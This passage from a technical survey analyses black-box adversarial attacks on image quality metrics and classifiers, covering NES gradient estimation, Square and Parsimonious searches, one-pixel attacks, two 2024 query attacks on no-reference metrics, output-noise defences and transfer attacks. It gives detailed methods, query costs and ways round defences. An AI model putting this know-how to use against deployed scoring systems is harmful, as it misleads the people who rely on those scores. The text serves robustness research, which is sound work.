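Ilyas and colleagues used σ = 0.001, η = 0.01, ε = 0.05 and a population of 50. It is unclear whether a population of 50 requires 50 queries or 100. Their text includes the shifted copies in the population, which would mean 25 pairs, but their pseudocode makes two queries for each of the 50 samples.

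These settings need adjusting for a quality metric. A budget of 0.05 is almost 13 levels out of 255, enough to leave visible noise, whereas Ran and colleagues allow only 3 levels. A single step of 0.01 would use 85% of that smaller budget. Keeping the original ratio of five steps to the budget requires a step of about 0.0024.

The shift size can also be too small for ordinary image files, which store whole numbers from 0 to 255. With σ = 0.001, the typical shift is a quarter of a level. Rounding then leaves about 95% of the pixel values unchanged, so the copies no longer match the shifts in the formula. One solution is to randomly shift every value up or down by one level. The calculations below also hold for such shifts.

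### How accurate an estimate 100 queries give

Suppose the score is linear near x, with true gradient g, so that f(x + δ) = f(x) + g·δ. Each pair of queries then measures the slope along uᵢ exactly, and the estimate becomes

ĝ = (1/n) · Σ (g·uᵢ) uᵢ

To find how closely ĝ points along g, we split each uᵢ into a part along g and a part perpendicular to it. Let aᵢ be the signed length of the part along g, which follows a standard normal distribution. The measured slope along uᵢ is then ‖g‖aᵢ.

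- Along g, the estimate has length (‖g‖/n) · Σ aᵢ². The average of aᵢ² is 1, so this is about ‖g‖, the correct length.
- In each of the d − 1 perpendicular directions, the estimate is a sum of random terms with mean 0 and total variance of about ‖g‖²/n. Together, these directions contribute a length of about ‖g‖ · √((d − 1)/n).

The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is the first length divided by the length of the whole estimate:

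cos ≈ 1 / √(1 + (d − 1)/n) ≈ √(n/(n + d))

A 224 × 224 colour image has d = 150,528 pixel values. With 50 pairs of queries, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is √(50/150,578) ≈ 0.018, where 1 would mean they point in the same direction and 0 would mean they are unrelated. The estimate is therefore almost all noise, and it is about 55 times longer than the true gradient.

Ilyas and colleagues give a bound under which the list of n measured slopes, suitably scaled, has nearly the same length as the true gradient. They state the bound for the image-sized estimate built from those slopes, but it doesn't apply there. This doesn't harm the attack, because a signed step doesn't depend on the estimate's length.

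*QEBA* (2020), which introduces an attack on classifiers, gives a similar formula for the accuracy of a gradient estimated from B queries in m dimensions. The expected cosine between the estimated and true gradients is c · √(B/m), where c lies between 2/π and 1. For a 224 × 224 colour image and 100 queries, the paper gives a cosine of around 0.02.

The next calculation converts the cosine into a change in the score. Suppose the true gradient's values have a roughly normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s_g. Write zⱼ for the estimated gradient at pixel value j, divided by its standard deviation. Its correlation ρ with the true gradient equals the cosine, so

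gⱼ = s_g · (ρzⱼ + √(1 − ρ²) · wⱼ)

where wⱼ is unrelated noise. A step of size η in the direction sign(zⱼ) changes the score, on average, by

η · E[gⱼ · sign(zⱼ)] = η · s_g · ρ · E|zⱼ|

The noise term disappears because wⱼ is equally likely to be positive or negative. A white-box step gains η · E|gⱼ| = η · s_g · E|zⱼ|, since both distributions have the same shape. The ratio of the two gains is ρ, so a signed step based on 100 queries gains about 1.8% of what a white-box step of the same size would.

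Only 50.6% of the signs in the estimated gradient are correct. The attack still works because this small majority adds up over 150,528 values, and because the signs are more often correct where the gradient is large.

| Pairs | Queries | Cosine, and share of the white-box gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 0.018 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 0.058 |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.18 |
| 50,000 | 100,000 | 0.50 |

The share of the gain also depends on how the gradient is spread across the pixel values. With few pairs, the share is about √(2n/π) · ‖g‖₂/‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute gradient values. If all the gradient values have the same magnitude, the share for 50 pairs falls to 1.5%. If only a tenth of the pixel values affect the score, as when a metric scores only a small crop, it rises to 5.8%.

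### Why not measure one pixel value at a time?

An attacker could also use 100 queries to measure the gradient exactly for 50 pixel values, with one query above and one below each value. Setting the rest of the gradient to zero gives an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is typically also 0.018. But a signed step would change only those 50 values and achieve 0.03% of the white-box step's gain, about 1/55 of the NES gain.

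NES thus gains more because the l∞ limit lets every pixel value change by the full step. It has a weak estimate for every value, while measuring one value at a time gives exact derivatives for only 50. Under an l2 limit, the attacker could concentrate the whole perturbation on those 50 values, and the two methods would gain about the same. After 301,056 queries, measuring one value at a time gives the exact gradient, whereas the NES estimate still has a cosine of only 0.71 with it.

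*Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026) uses a similar estimator against programs that read text from images, and notes that the number of queries per step doesn't depend on image size. But with the same number of queries, the estimate is less accurate for larger images. With 50 pairs, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is 0.009 for a 512 × 384 image, half the value for a 224 × 224 image. To keep the same accuracy, the number of queries must grow in proportion to the number of pixel values.

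### Many rough steps

Repeating the estimate lets the attacker recover some of the lost gain. Suppose the score is still linear and, as in Ilyas and colleagues' settings, the budget is five times the step size. Each pixel value then moves up or down among 11 positions, from five steps below its original value to five steps above.

Each step has a probability of ½ + δ of going in the right direction. In the long run, the value spends a share of its time at position k proportional to ((½ + δ)/(½ − δ))ᵏ. For a small δ, its average displacement is about 40δ steps, or 8δε. A single step using the whole budget would give an average displacement of 2δε. Repetition therefore quadruples the gain, from 1.8% to about 7% of the white-box gain. The attack gets close to this limit after about 75 rounds, or 7,500 queries.

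More rounds at the same step size don't help, because the values keep moving back and forth. Steps a quarter as large would raise the ceiling to about 24%, but the attack would take roughly 14 times as long to reach it. Ilyas and colleagues add momentum, which reduces the noise by averaging the estimates from successive rounds.

If the score were perfectly linear, using all the queries on one estimate would be even better. The table gives 18% of the white-box gain for 10,000 queries and a single step of the full budget. But real scores aren't linear, as the failed one-step attack on HyperIQA showed, so an attacker can't rely on one large step.

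Estimates this poor can still be enough to fool a classifier. Ilyas and colleagues attacked InceptionV3, which takes images of 299 × 299 pixels, and tried to make it assign a randomly chosen wrong label to each of 1,000 images. They succeeded for 99.2% of the images, with a median of 11,550 queries, even though each estimate had a cosine of only about 0.01 with the true gradient by the formula above. A small share of the white-box gain was enough because classifiers are so sensitive to changes along the gradient.

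Queries can also cost money. Ilyas and colleagues cite an image-recognition service that gave 2,500 free predictions and then charged at least $2.40 per thousand. Under that pricing, the median attack would cost about $22. An attacker could afford that for one valuable product photo, but attacking a whole catalogue would be expensive.

### A number from every query

A quality metric gives a query attacker more useful feedback than a classifier that returns only a label, because a small change to the image usually leaves the label the same but changes the metric's score at least slightly. A metric also returns the same kind of score every time, while a classifier that returns confidence scores may not. Google Cloud Vision, which Ilyas and colleagues also fooled, returned scores for a varying list of labels, so the label they wanted could be missing.

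However, random noise changed HyperIQA's score by only 2.09 points out of 100 in a test by Yang and colleagues. The linear model helps to explain this small change. In 150,528 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so moving every pixel value up or down at random typically changes the score by only 0.3% as much as moving each one in the right direction.

This is less of a problem for NES than for methods that need a starting perturbation with a noticeable effect. NES only has to measure small changes accurately and combine them. Its 1.8% gain is almost six times the typical effect of a random step.

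The test does suggest how small those changes are, because its noise was 150 times as strong as the usual NES shift. If the score changes in proportion to the noise, a copy with σ = 0.001 differs from the original by about 0.014 points, and the two copies in a pair differ by about 0.028. Part of the 2.09-point change may come from the metric correctly penalising the noise, in which case the differences NES uses are even smaller.

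The gradient can be harder to estimate from scores near the end of the scale. Ran and colleagues use an S-shaped logistic curve to map every metric's output onto a ten-point scale. At 95% of the way up such a curve, the slope is about a fifth of its value in the middle. The sign of the gradient stays the same, but the differences in score between copies are smaller and harder to detect.

### Rounded and noisy scores

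Rounding can remove these differences. When paired scores differ by 0.028 points, rounding them to two decimals still allows a usable estimate. All 50 pairs surround the same image, so if the metric returns whole numbers, every difference is zero and the attacker learns nothing, unless the image's score is very close to a rounding threshold.

The attacker can respond by increasing σ. With σ = 0.036, about 9 levels out of 255, each copy's score would typically change by half a point. The two scores in each pair would then differ by about one point, and rounding to whole numbers would reduce the cosine by only about 7%. The copies would be visibly noisy, but this doesn't matter because the attacker uses them only to estimate the gradient. But the score may not be close to linear over that distance, so the estimate may be a poor guide to the slope at x.

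On a five-star rating, each star covers 20 points of a 100-point scale, so the same calculation would require σ of about 0.7, which would destroy the picture. The attacker needs another method, such as the one Ilyas and colleagues developed for classifiers that return only labels. It queries 50 copies of the image, each with small random noise added, and uses the average rank of the desired label in place of a score. To keep this average informative, the attack starts from an image that already has the desired label and moves it towards the original. It succeeded on 90 of 100 images but needed a median of 2.7 million queries, more than 200 times as many as with full scores.

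The owner of a metric can also add random noise to its output, a defence that *Output Randomization* (2021) proposes for classifiers. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of τ points and a shifted copy typically changes the score by s points. The cosine becomes

cos ≈ √(n/d) / √(1 + τ²/(2s²))

With τ = 0.1 and s = 0.014, the cosine falls from 0.018 to 0.0035. Noise of a tenth of a point would hardly affect an honest user, since it would reorder only images with almost equal scores. But if the attacker raises σ from 0.001 to 0.01, s rises tenfold and the cosine recovers to 0.016. Output noise is therefore a good defence only if it is large enough to make the attacker use shifts over which the score is no longer nearly linear.

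Some metrics are themselves noisy. If HyperIQA crops each input at random, it may score the two copies in a pair on different crops, which could easily cause a difference larger than 0.028 points. Abrupt changes in the score can have a similar effect. *NATTACK* (2019) reports that NES performs better on some classifiers than others, and suggests that its estimates become unstable when a network's outputs are less smooth.

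### Low-frequency sampling

The cosine depends on the number of dimensions in which the attacker draws random shifts, and reducing that number can make the estimate more accurate. In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) reduce it with the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of waves. They draw random amplitudes for only the longest waves, set the others to zero, and convert the result back into pixels. The shifts then look like soft blotches instead of fine grain.

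Let r be the fraction of frequencies kept in each direction. A 224 × 224 colour image then has d′ = 3 × (224r)² random amplitudes. If a share κ² of the gradient's squared length lies in these frequencies, the cosine becomes

cos ≈ κ · √(n/(n + d′))

The table gives the result for 50 pairs. The last column is the share of the gradient that must lie in the chosen frequencies for the method to match ordinary NES.

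| r | Random amplitudes | Cosine if the whole gradient is low-frequency | Share needed to match ordinary NES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary NES) | 150,528 | 0.018 | 100% |
| 1/2 | 37,632 | 0.036 | 25% |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 0.144 | 1.6% |

Low-frequency sampling helps only if the score responds more strongly to broad patterns than to fine ones. If the gradient were spread evenly over all frequencies, losing part of it would exactly offset the benefit of sampling in fewer dimensions.

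Classifiers seem to meet this condition. Guo and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 with a budget of 0.03 and at most 100,000 queries. With r = 1/2, the median number of queries fell from 22,389 to 12,444, and the success rate rose from 94.7% to 98.6%. The average perturbation size was almost the same, at a PSNR of about 35 dB.

Keeping too few frequencies makes the perturbation larger and can make the attack fail. In a white-box test by Guo and colleagues, an attack limited to r = 1/8 still succeeded on every image, but its mean squared error was 2.5 times as large as without the limit. At r = 1/32, which leaves 147 amplitudes, the attack succeeded on only 56% of images.

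Quality metrics may not show the same benefit. Guo and colleagues argue that the broad patterns in a photo carry most of the information about its content, while the fine ones are often noise. A classifier can largely ignore that noise, but a quality metric has to detect it, along with blur and lost texture, so its score may depend heavily on high frequencies. The white-box attack IOI is some evidence for this, since it still raises scores after removing the strongest, mostly low-frequency components of its perturbation. A simple test would be to add low-frequency noise and ordinary noise of equal length to the same photos and compare how much each changes the metric's score.

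Low-frequency shifts may also help if a website compresses uploaded images, because compression can erase fine grain before the metric scores the image, but broad patterns are more likely to survive. Guo and colleagues tested this on a classifier protected by JPEG compression or by reducing colours to 3 bits per channel. An attack with ordinary noise made no progress, whereas its low-frequency version succeeded on most images. They used the boundary attack, which relies only on labels, so the result is encouraging for low-frequency NES but doesn't test it.

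### Other ways to improve the estimate

Low-frequency sampling is one way to use prior knowledge about the gradient. *Prior Convictions* (2018) links NES to least squares, a standard method of fitting equations to data, and shows that least squares is the best possible approach when the attacker knows nothing about the gradient. But attackers usually know that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, and that the gradient changes little from one small step to the next, so earlier estimates remain useful.

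The attacker could also start from a source metric. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019) biases the random shifts towards the gradient of a classifier that the attacker already has. Even a weak resemblance would help, because a source gradient with a cosine of 0.1 to the target's gradient is more than five times as accurate as an NES estimate from 100 queries. In *SEGA*, Liu and colleagues go further and apply Gaussian smoothing to the source metrics themselves, which requires no queries to the target.

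Attackers can also reduce the random variation in the estimate. *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (2025) introduces ZoAR. The plain method took 5.92 times as many iterations as ZoAR to fool a classifier of handwritten digits. The advantage was smaller with an update rule that already reduced the variation. Each digit image has only 784 pixel values, so 50 pairs would give a cosine of about 0.24 even without such improvements. The speed-up may not carry over to photographs with hundreds of times as many values.

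### Very few tests on quality metrics

Almost all the evidence for NES comes from attacks on classifiers. Gushchin and colleagues included it in their defence benchmark, but their tables average its results with those of 13 other attacks. They don't give a separate figure for how much NES changes an undefended metric's score.

The papers that introduced query attacks on quality metrics do little to fill this gap. Ran and colleagues compare their method with an attack designed for video metrics, and Yang and colleagues mainly compare theirs with three transfer attacks. The attacks in the MSU robustness benchmark follow gradients or use universal perturbations, and Chen and colleagues tested their latent-space version of NES only on classifiers.

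The white-box attack in *Beyond Score Changes* moved DBCNN's scores by 67 points on average with changes of at most 1.3 levels. If NES with 7,500 queries achieves 7% of such a gain, it would move them by roughly 5 points. That could be enough to reorder images with similar scores, but not to raise a poor photo's score to excellent. This estimate could be too high, because an iterative white-box attack benefits from following the exact gradient as it changes. It could also be too low, because DBCNN's scores can't move beyond the ends of the scale, which limits the white-box gain but would hardly affect a 5-point change. Momentum, smaller steps or a better choice of random shifts could also increase the gain from NES.

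## Query attacks by direct search

An attacker who uses NES spends queries on estimating a gradient before changing the image. In a direct search, every query tests an image that the attacker might keep. The attacker submits a changed image, reads the score, and keeps the change only if the score has moved in the right direction. With s = 1 for an attack that raises the score and s = −1 for one that lowers it, the rule is

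if s · f(x′ + δ) > s · f(x′), replace x′ with x′ + δ

The methods differ mainly in how they choose δ, which depends largely on the perturbation limit.

### Squares and blocks under an l∞ limit

If the score were linear, the best perturbation within an l∞ limit would move every pixel value up or down by the full ε. Moon, An and Song found in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) that white-box PGD attacks on a classifier also end mostly at these extremes. A search can therefore fix the size of each change at ε and choose only its sign. A 224 × 224 colour image still has 2 to the power of 150,528 combinations of signs, so practical methods set whole blocks of pixels at once.

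*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each +ε or −ε in every colour channel. It then tests one square per query, at a random position and with a single random sign per channel. The squares start at 5% of the image's area, and the attack halves this area eight times over 10,000 queries. In a 224 × 224 image, the squares' sides shrink from 50 pixels to 3.

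Squares work well because the first layer of many neural networks applies small square filters across the image. A filter responds most strongly when the change covers all of its input. An a × b rectangle fully covers (a − k + 1)(b − k + 1) positions of a k × k filter. With 36 pixels to change and 3 × 3 filters, a 6 × 6 square covers 16 positions, a 3 × 12 strip covers 10, and scattered pixels usually cover none. In tests on the classifier ResNet-50, changing squares instead of the same number of scattered pixels cut the average number of queries from 339 to 73.

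Parsimonious, the attack by Moon and colleagues, works through a grid of blocks more systematically:

1. Set every pixel value to −ε and divide the pattern into blocks of 32 × 32 pixels, separately for each colour channel.
2. Test the effect of switching each block to +ε, and sort the blocks by how much they improve the score.
3. Test the top block again, because earlier switches may have changed its effect. Switch it if it is still the best, or put it back in the list with its new value. Stop when the best block no longer helps.
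4. Check in the same way whether switching any block back to −ε helps.
5. Split every block into four and repeat.

The sorted list saves queries because the attacker retests only the blocks at the top. This assumes that switching a block helps less after other blocks have switched. Moon and colleagues give a two-pixel counterexample in which the same switch gains 0.57 on its own but 1.43 after the other pixel has switched. The list would underrate such a switch, although the method still worked well in their experiments.

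Most of their attacks on classifiers ended while the blocks were still large, because the label had already changed. An attack on a quality metric has no such stopping point. On the 256 × 256 pattern they used, testing every block once takes 192 queries with 32 × 32 blocks, 768 with 16 × 16, 3,072 with 8 × 8 and 12,288 with 4 × 4. An attacker with 10,000 queries would run out partway through the 4 × 4 blocks, which could seriously weaken the attack against a metric that responds mainly to fine detail.

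Gushchin and colleagues list Parsimonious with a PSNR limit, but an l∞ limit would restrict this attack in almost the same way. The attack changes every pixel value by exactly ε, except those near black or white, so an l∞ limit of 3 levels and a PSNR floor of 38.6 dB allow the same perturbations.

### Patches and single pixels

A PSNR floor limits the total squared error, so an attacker can make large changes in one place by leaving the rest of the image alone. Square's version for this kind of limit picks two windows, erases the perturbation in one, and uses the squared error this frees to put a stronger pattern in the other.

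Patch-RS confines the perturbation to one patch and searches at random for a patch that works. It is part of *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a set of random searches for changes confined to a few pixels, a patch or a frame around the picture. *Sparse-RS* reports very high success rates against classifiers with patches of 20 × 20 pixels in 224 × 224 images, or 0.8% of the picture. Under a PSNR floor of 40 dB, every value in such a patch could change by about 29 levels. That is enough to leave a visible mark in a clear sky, so a lower quality score would be weak evidence that the metric had made an error.

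An l0 limit allows any change to a fixed number of pixels, and the one-pixel attack searches for the best position and colour. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, use differential evolution, which improves a population of candidates by combining them. As the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes, the attack starts with 400 candidates, each a list of five numbers: two coordinates and three colour values. In the usual form of the method, a new candidate combines three old ones:

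c = p₁ + F · (p₂ − p₃)

F is often 0.5. With this value, if p₁, p₂ and p₃ lie at (100, 80), (60, 40) and (40, 60), the new candidate lies at (110, 70). The same formula gives its colour. The new candidate replaces an existing one only if it scores better. As the candidates gather around good positions, the differences between them shrink, so the search takes smaller steps without a preset schedule.

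Su and colleagues could push 68.36% of 32 × 32 pixel images from CIFAR-10 into at least one wrong class by changing one pixel. The figure was 16.04% for ImageNet's much larger photographs, and much of the drop is probably because one pixel is a far smaller part of the image. A single pixel should likewise have less effect on quality metrics that average over the whole image when the image is larger. The one-pixel attack that flipped most of LPIPS's judgements used images of only 64 × 64 pixels.

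Changing more pixels can make the attack less visible. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) changes five pixels and includes the size of the change in the objective, which reduces the average distortion to 19.39 levels per channel. With 400 new candidates per round, however, the initial population and 20 rounds take 8,400 queries.

### Ran and colleagues' bi-directional loss

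Ran and colleagues designed a direct search for no-reference metrics. If such a search maximised the squared change in the score, (f(x′) − f(x))², it could push the score in the direction with less room to change, because this objective rewards increases and decreases equally. Suppose a photo scores 8.5 out of 10 and the first random change raises it to 8.6. The search would then keep changes that raise the score further, for a total gain of at most 1.5 points, when it could have lowered the score by up to 8.5.

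The bi-directional loss fixes the direction in advance:

L(x′) = f(x′) if f(x) is above the midpoint of the scale

L(x′) = −f(x′) otherwise

The attacker minimises L, which lowers the scores of good images and raises those of poor ones. The direction of the change depends on the metric's score for the original image, so the attacker doesn't need human ratings.

The choice of loss affected the order of the images more than the size of the score changes. Against TReS, a metric built on a transformer network, the SROCC with the MOS on the CSIQ dataset was 0.39 with squared error and −0.28 with the bi-directional loss, while the average score change rose only from 44% to 49% of the largest possible. Against LIQE, a metric that also learns related tasks, both losses moved scores on the LIVE dataset by 32% of the largest possible change, but the SROCC was 0.79 with squared error and 0.39 with the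 bi-directional loss. Ran and colleagues write that their bi-directional loss does better on all four metrics, but on the TID2013 dataset the SROCC for DBCNN was −0.24 with squared error and 0.33 with the bi-directional loss.

The search itself closely resembles Square. It starts with random noise of +3 or −3 levels, then repeatedly overwrites randomly placed squares with new values of ±3. There are two squares per query for most metrics and eight for LIQE. The side of each square is

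side = √(γ · height · width)

For most metrics, γ starts at 0.04, and the attack halves it nine times over 10,000 one-query iterations. In a 512 × 512 image, this shrinks each square's side from about 102 pixels to between 4 and 5. The attack finds helpful broad patterns with the early squares and adjusts details with the later ones. The description of the squares is slightly inconsistent, because the text gives each colour channel its own sign, while the pseudocode copies one sample to all three channels, which would make every change grey.

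The table gives the SROCC with the MOS before and after the attack, followed by the average change as a share of the largest possible change. All three datasets contain artificially distorted images.

| Metric | LIVE | CSIQ | TID2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBCNN | 0.96 → 0.32 (30%) | 0.89 → −0.07 (44%) | 0.86 → 0.33 (32%) |
| UNIQUE | 0.97 → 0.01 (33%) | 0.77 → −0.31 (45%) | 0.80 → −0.41 (33%) |
| TReS | 0.97 → 0.14 (34%) | 0.91 → −0.28 (49%) | 0.93 → −0.23 (31%) |
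| LIQE | 0.97 → 0.39 (32%) | 0.87 → 0.26 (32%) | 0.80 → 0.21 (18%) |

The typical effect is much smaller than in the showcase photo, whose score fell from 8.52 to 0.25. That fall is 110% of the "largest possible" change by Ran and colleagues' formula, because the formula uses a minimum score of 1 but the scores can go down to 0.

They describe LIQE as relatively robust and attribute this to its training on several tasks. But its scores on LIVE moved as far as those of the other metrics, and each result comes from only 50 images. With 50 images, an SROCC near zero has a standard error of about 0.14, so the gap between LIQE and DBCNN on LIVE (0.39 and 0.32) could easily be chance. LIQE's advantage on CSIQ is more convincing. Repeating the attack with ten random seeds changed the results very little, but this tests only the variation due to randomness in the search, not the variation due to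 the choice of images.

The attack is much stronger when the perturbation limit is larger. For DBCNN on LIVE, the score change was 11% of the largest possible at ±1 level, 22% at ±2, 30% at ±3 and 41% at ±5. The SROCC fell from 0.88 at ±1 to −0.21 at ±5. UNIQUE's scores were still changing after the full 10,000 queries, so the attack had not yet reached its full effect.

Ran and colleagues also adapted an earlier attack on video metrics, which places its squares on a fixed grid. Their own attack changed scores more on average for every metric on every dataset. However, the video attack lowered DBCNN's SROCC further on two of the three datasets, including TID2013, where SROCC fell to −0.49, compared with 0.35 under their own attack.

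### Yang and colleagues' score boundaries

Yang and colleagues took a different route and gave the metric an artificial version of a class boundary. This let them reuse SurFree, a query attack on classifiers that needs to know only whether an image has crossed a boundary. For an image scoring 50 or less out of 100, the boundary is

b = f(x) + γ · (100 − f(x))

For higher scores, the boundary is b = f(x) − γ · f(x), and the attack has to push the score below it. Once the image crosses a boundary, the attack sets a new one further on, up to 20 in total.

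The attack adapts the spacing between boundaries to the image. The first boundary is at γ = 0.02, which is 0.01 above the starting value. If the first successful change reaches γ = 0.04, the attack moves that boundary to 0.03, widening the gap to 0.02. Each new gap equals the last, so the next boundary is at 0.05. If 200 attempts fail to cross a boundary, the attack halves the gap, and it stops once the gap is below 1/400.

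To cross each boundary, the attack follows these steps:

1. Take one of two sharp photographs and subtract a slightly blurred copy. This leaves fine texture and scattered noise.
2. Erase this pattern except at the edges and in the eye-catching areas of the image under attack.
3. Multiply the pattern by a random factor between −0.1 and 0.1, and clip it to the JND limit, which sets a visibility threshold for each pixel.
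4. Add it to the image and query the metric. If the score doesn't cross the boundary, return to step 3 and draw a new factor.
5. Search along an arc for a smaller perturbation that still crosses.

The arc needs a second direction. Let u be the direction of the successful pattern, d its length, and v a random low-frequency direction perpendicular to u. The candidates are

x(θ) = x + d · cos θ · (u · cos θ + v · sin θ)

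where x is the image at the start of the step. At θ = 0, the candidate is the image that has just crossed the boundary. As θ grows, the candidate moves around a semicircle back towards x, and its distance from x is d · cos θ. At 30° the perturbation is 13% shorter, and at 60° it is half as long. The attack uses bisection to look for the shortest perturbation that still crosses.

This curve is an arc of the circle whose diameter joins x to the starting candidate. If the boundary were a straight line through that candidate, its nearest point to x would lie on this circle, because the lines from that point to x and to the candidate would meet at a right angle. Real boundaries curve, but the arc is a reasonable guess over short distances. Shrinking the texture pattern without adding v would usually take the image back across the boundary.

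After the search, the attack clips the image to the JND limit again. The published algorithm doesn't query the clipped image, so the image may fall slightly short of the boundary that the attack has recorded as crossed.

Yang and colleagues allowed 8,000 queries per image and attacked crops of 224 × 224 pixels. The table gives the SROCC and mean absolute error, both measured against the MOS, before and after the attack. The CONTRIQUE metric learns its image features without human ratings.

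| Metric | LIVE, SROCC | LIVE, error | CLIVE, SROCC | CLIVE, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBCNN | 0.953 → 0.399 | 9.8 → 20.9 | 0.813 → 0.115 | 8.4 → 18.3 |
| HyperIQA | 0.976 → 0.833 | 4.1 → 13.0 | 0.854 → 0.406 | 8.1 → 14.6 |
| SFA | 0.843 → 0.595 | 12.0 → 15.5 | 0.805 → 0.337 | 9.2 → 16.5 |
| CONTRIQUE | 0.868 → 0.571 | 14.7 → 19.4 | 0.714 → 0.067 | 18.2 → 21.3 |

The abstract gives the fall in DBCNN's SROCC as 0.638, but the table gives 0.554 on LIVE and 0.699 on CLIVE.

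All four metrics ended with a lower SROCC on CLIVE. Yang and colleagues suggest that metrics are easier to attack on real camera distortions, which are more varied. CONTRIQUE almost completely lost its ranking order on CLIVE, but its average error rose by only 3 points because that error was already large.

Further tests on DBCNN with LIVE separate the parts of the attack:

| Setting | SROCC after attack | Error after attack |
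|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 0.399 | 20.9 |
| Fixed boundaries | 0.885 | 15.2 |
| Always raise the score | 0.880 | 20.5 |
| Whole photographs instead of their texture | 0.793 | 17.0 |
| Pattern at edges only | 0.465 | 20.8 |
| Pattern in eye-catching areas only | 0.721 | 17.1 |
| No JND limit | −0.299 | 29.9 |

Adaptive boundaries did far better than fixed ones, but the comparison favours the adaptive ones. The fixed boundaries rose by 0.01 each time, so 20 of them could take an image only 20% of the way from its original score to the end of the scale. An image that started at 40 would have a final target of 52. Fixed boundaries spaced further apart might have closed much of the gap.

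Always raising the score produced almost the same average error as the full attack but left the order of the images largely intact. This real metric shows the same pattern as the invented five-image example near the start.

The texture pattern matters more than Yang and colleagues suggest. They tried ten photographs one at a time and concluded that the content has little effect, but SROCC ranged from 0.412 to 0.649, which is wide compared with many of the differences in this field. The two photographs in the main attack gave 0.585 and 0.526 separately but 0.399 together, so having a choice of patterns may help.

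They also adapted SimBA, a classifier attack that changes one colour channel of one random pixel at a time. It left DBCNN with an SROCC of 0.771 after 8,000 queries and 0.713 after 20,000. But SimBA's perturbations were much smaller, with an average LPIPS distance from the originals of 0.006, compared with 0.082 for their own attack. As printed, their version also tests each pixel change on the original image instead of adding it to the changes already made. If that isn't a misprint, it would weaken the attack.

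### What a query buys

The clearest comparison with NES comes from attacks on classifiers. Each attack in the table is meant to make Inception v3 give any wrong label, with perturbations limited to 0.05 on a 0–1 pixel scale and at most 10,000 queries. The averages include only successful attacks.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 80.3% | 1,660 | 900 |
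| Parsimonious | 98.5% | 722 | 237 |
| Square | 99.7% | 197 | 24 |

Moon and colleagues ran NES and Parsimonious on the same 10,000 images, while Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square on 1,000. On the images where NES succeeded, Parsimonious needed an average of 376 queries. Its advantage in success rate grew when the perturbation limit was tighter. At a limit of 0.01, Parsimonious fooled the classifier on 81.3% of images, compared with 48.2% for NES.

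The linear model used for NES helps to explain the gap. Divide an image with d pixel values into B blocks, and use one query per block to find out whether raising it raises the score. If the gradient values within a block are unrelated, setting every block the right way achieves about

√(B/d)

of the white-box gain. For a 224 × 224 image, 100 queries give 2.6%, compared with 1.8% for NES. That is a modest improvement. But if neighbouring gradient values have the same sign, they add up instead of partly cancelling, and the share can approach 100%. Most of the advantage of squares and blocks therefore depends on smooth gradients, which quality metrics may not have.

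Ran and colleagues' results are only weak evidence that direct search also does better than NES on quality metrics. With changes of ±1 level, their attack moved DBCNN's scores by 11–18% of the largest possible change, or about 8 to 14 points if a typical image can move 75 points out of 100. The earlier estimate for NES on DBCNN was about 5 points, with 7,500 queries and changes of up to 1.3 levels. The evidence is weak because the images and query counts differ, and the NES figure is a calculation.

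Rounding the scores also affects a direct search differently from NES. Reversing the sign of a 3-level change over 4% of an image should move HyperIQA's score by about 0.07 points, judging by its response to random noise, whereas the scores of the two copies in an NES pair typically differ by 0.028. After the area has been halved nine times, the same calculation gives 0.003 points, so rounding to two decimals would leave the early search intact but hide most of the later improvements.

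Random variation in the scores is a bigger problem. A direct search compares each new image with the best score so far, and the usual algorithms never query that best image again. If a metric crops its input at random, one lucky crop can produce a score that better images then fail to beat. NES averages over many copies, so one lucky score does less harm. An attacker could query each new best image again, which would add few queries because most candidates don't beat the best score.

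Direct search can work better than gradient attacks on metrics whose gradients are hard to use. On one defended classifier with misleading gradients, PGD with 100 random restarts reduced accuracy to 36.0%, while a single run of Square, a direct search attack, reduced it to 2.4%. Direct search needs only the scores, so it can be a useful second test of a metric that seems to resist gradient attacks.

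### Successors in 2025 and 2026

The attacks by Ran and colleagues and Yang and colleagues are both from 2024, and no query attack designed for no-reference metrics has clearly replaced them. In September 2025, Liu and colleagues still described black-box attacks on these metrics as relatively underexplored. Because existing attacks need so many queries, they turned to transfer rather than looking for a search that needs fewer. Ran and colleagues' images rarely fool other metrics, so an attacker has to run a new search for each target metric.

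Newer query methods have come mainly from work on classifiers. *GreedyPixel* (2025) develops a greedy search over individual pixels. The 2026 attack in a diffusion model's latent space needs at most 360 or 720 queries in its basic form, but it changes images much more than Ran and colleagues' 3-level limit allows. Square is still used, including in the 2026 tests of BiRQA, but those tests cover full-reference metrics and don't show how many queries an attack on a no-reference metric would need today.

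## Attacks transferred from other metrics

A transfer attack is prepared on a source metric, so it avoids the thousands of queries that NES and direct search need. It works only if the source and target metrics have similar errors, and the errors of quality metrics often differ.

### Why an image might fool two metrics

Suppose an attacker takes one FGSM step of size ε along the gradient of a source metric. Close to the original image, the target's score changes by about

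ε · Σ tᵢ · sign(sᵢ)

where tᵢ and sᵢ are the gradients of the target and the source for pixel value i. By the same calculation as for NES, this is roughly the white-box gain multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. With a cosine of 0.1, the attacker gets about a tenth of the white-box gain. With a cosine of 0, the score hardly moves, and with a negative cosine it moves the wrong way.

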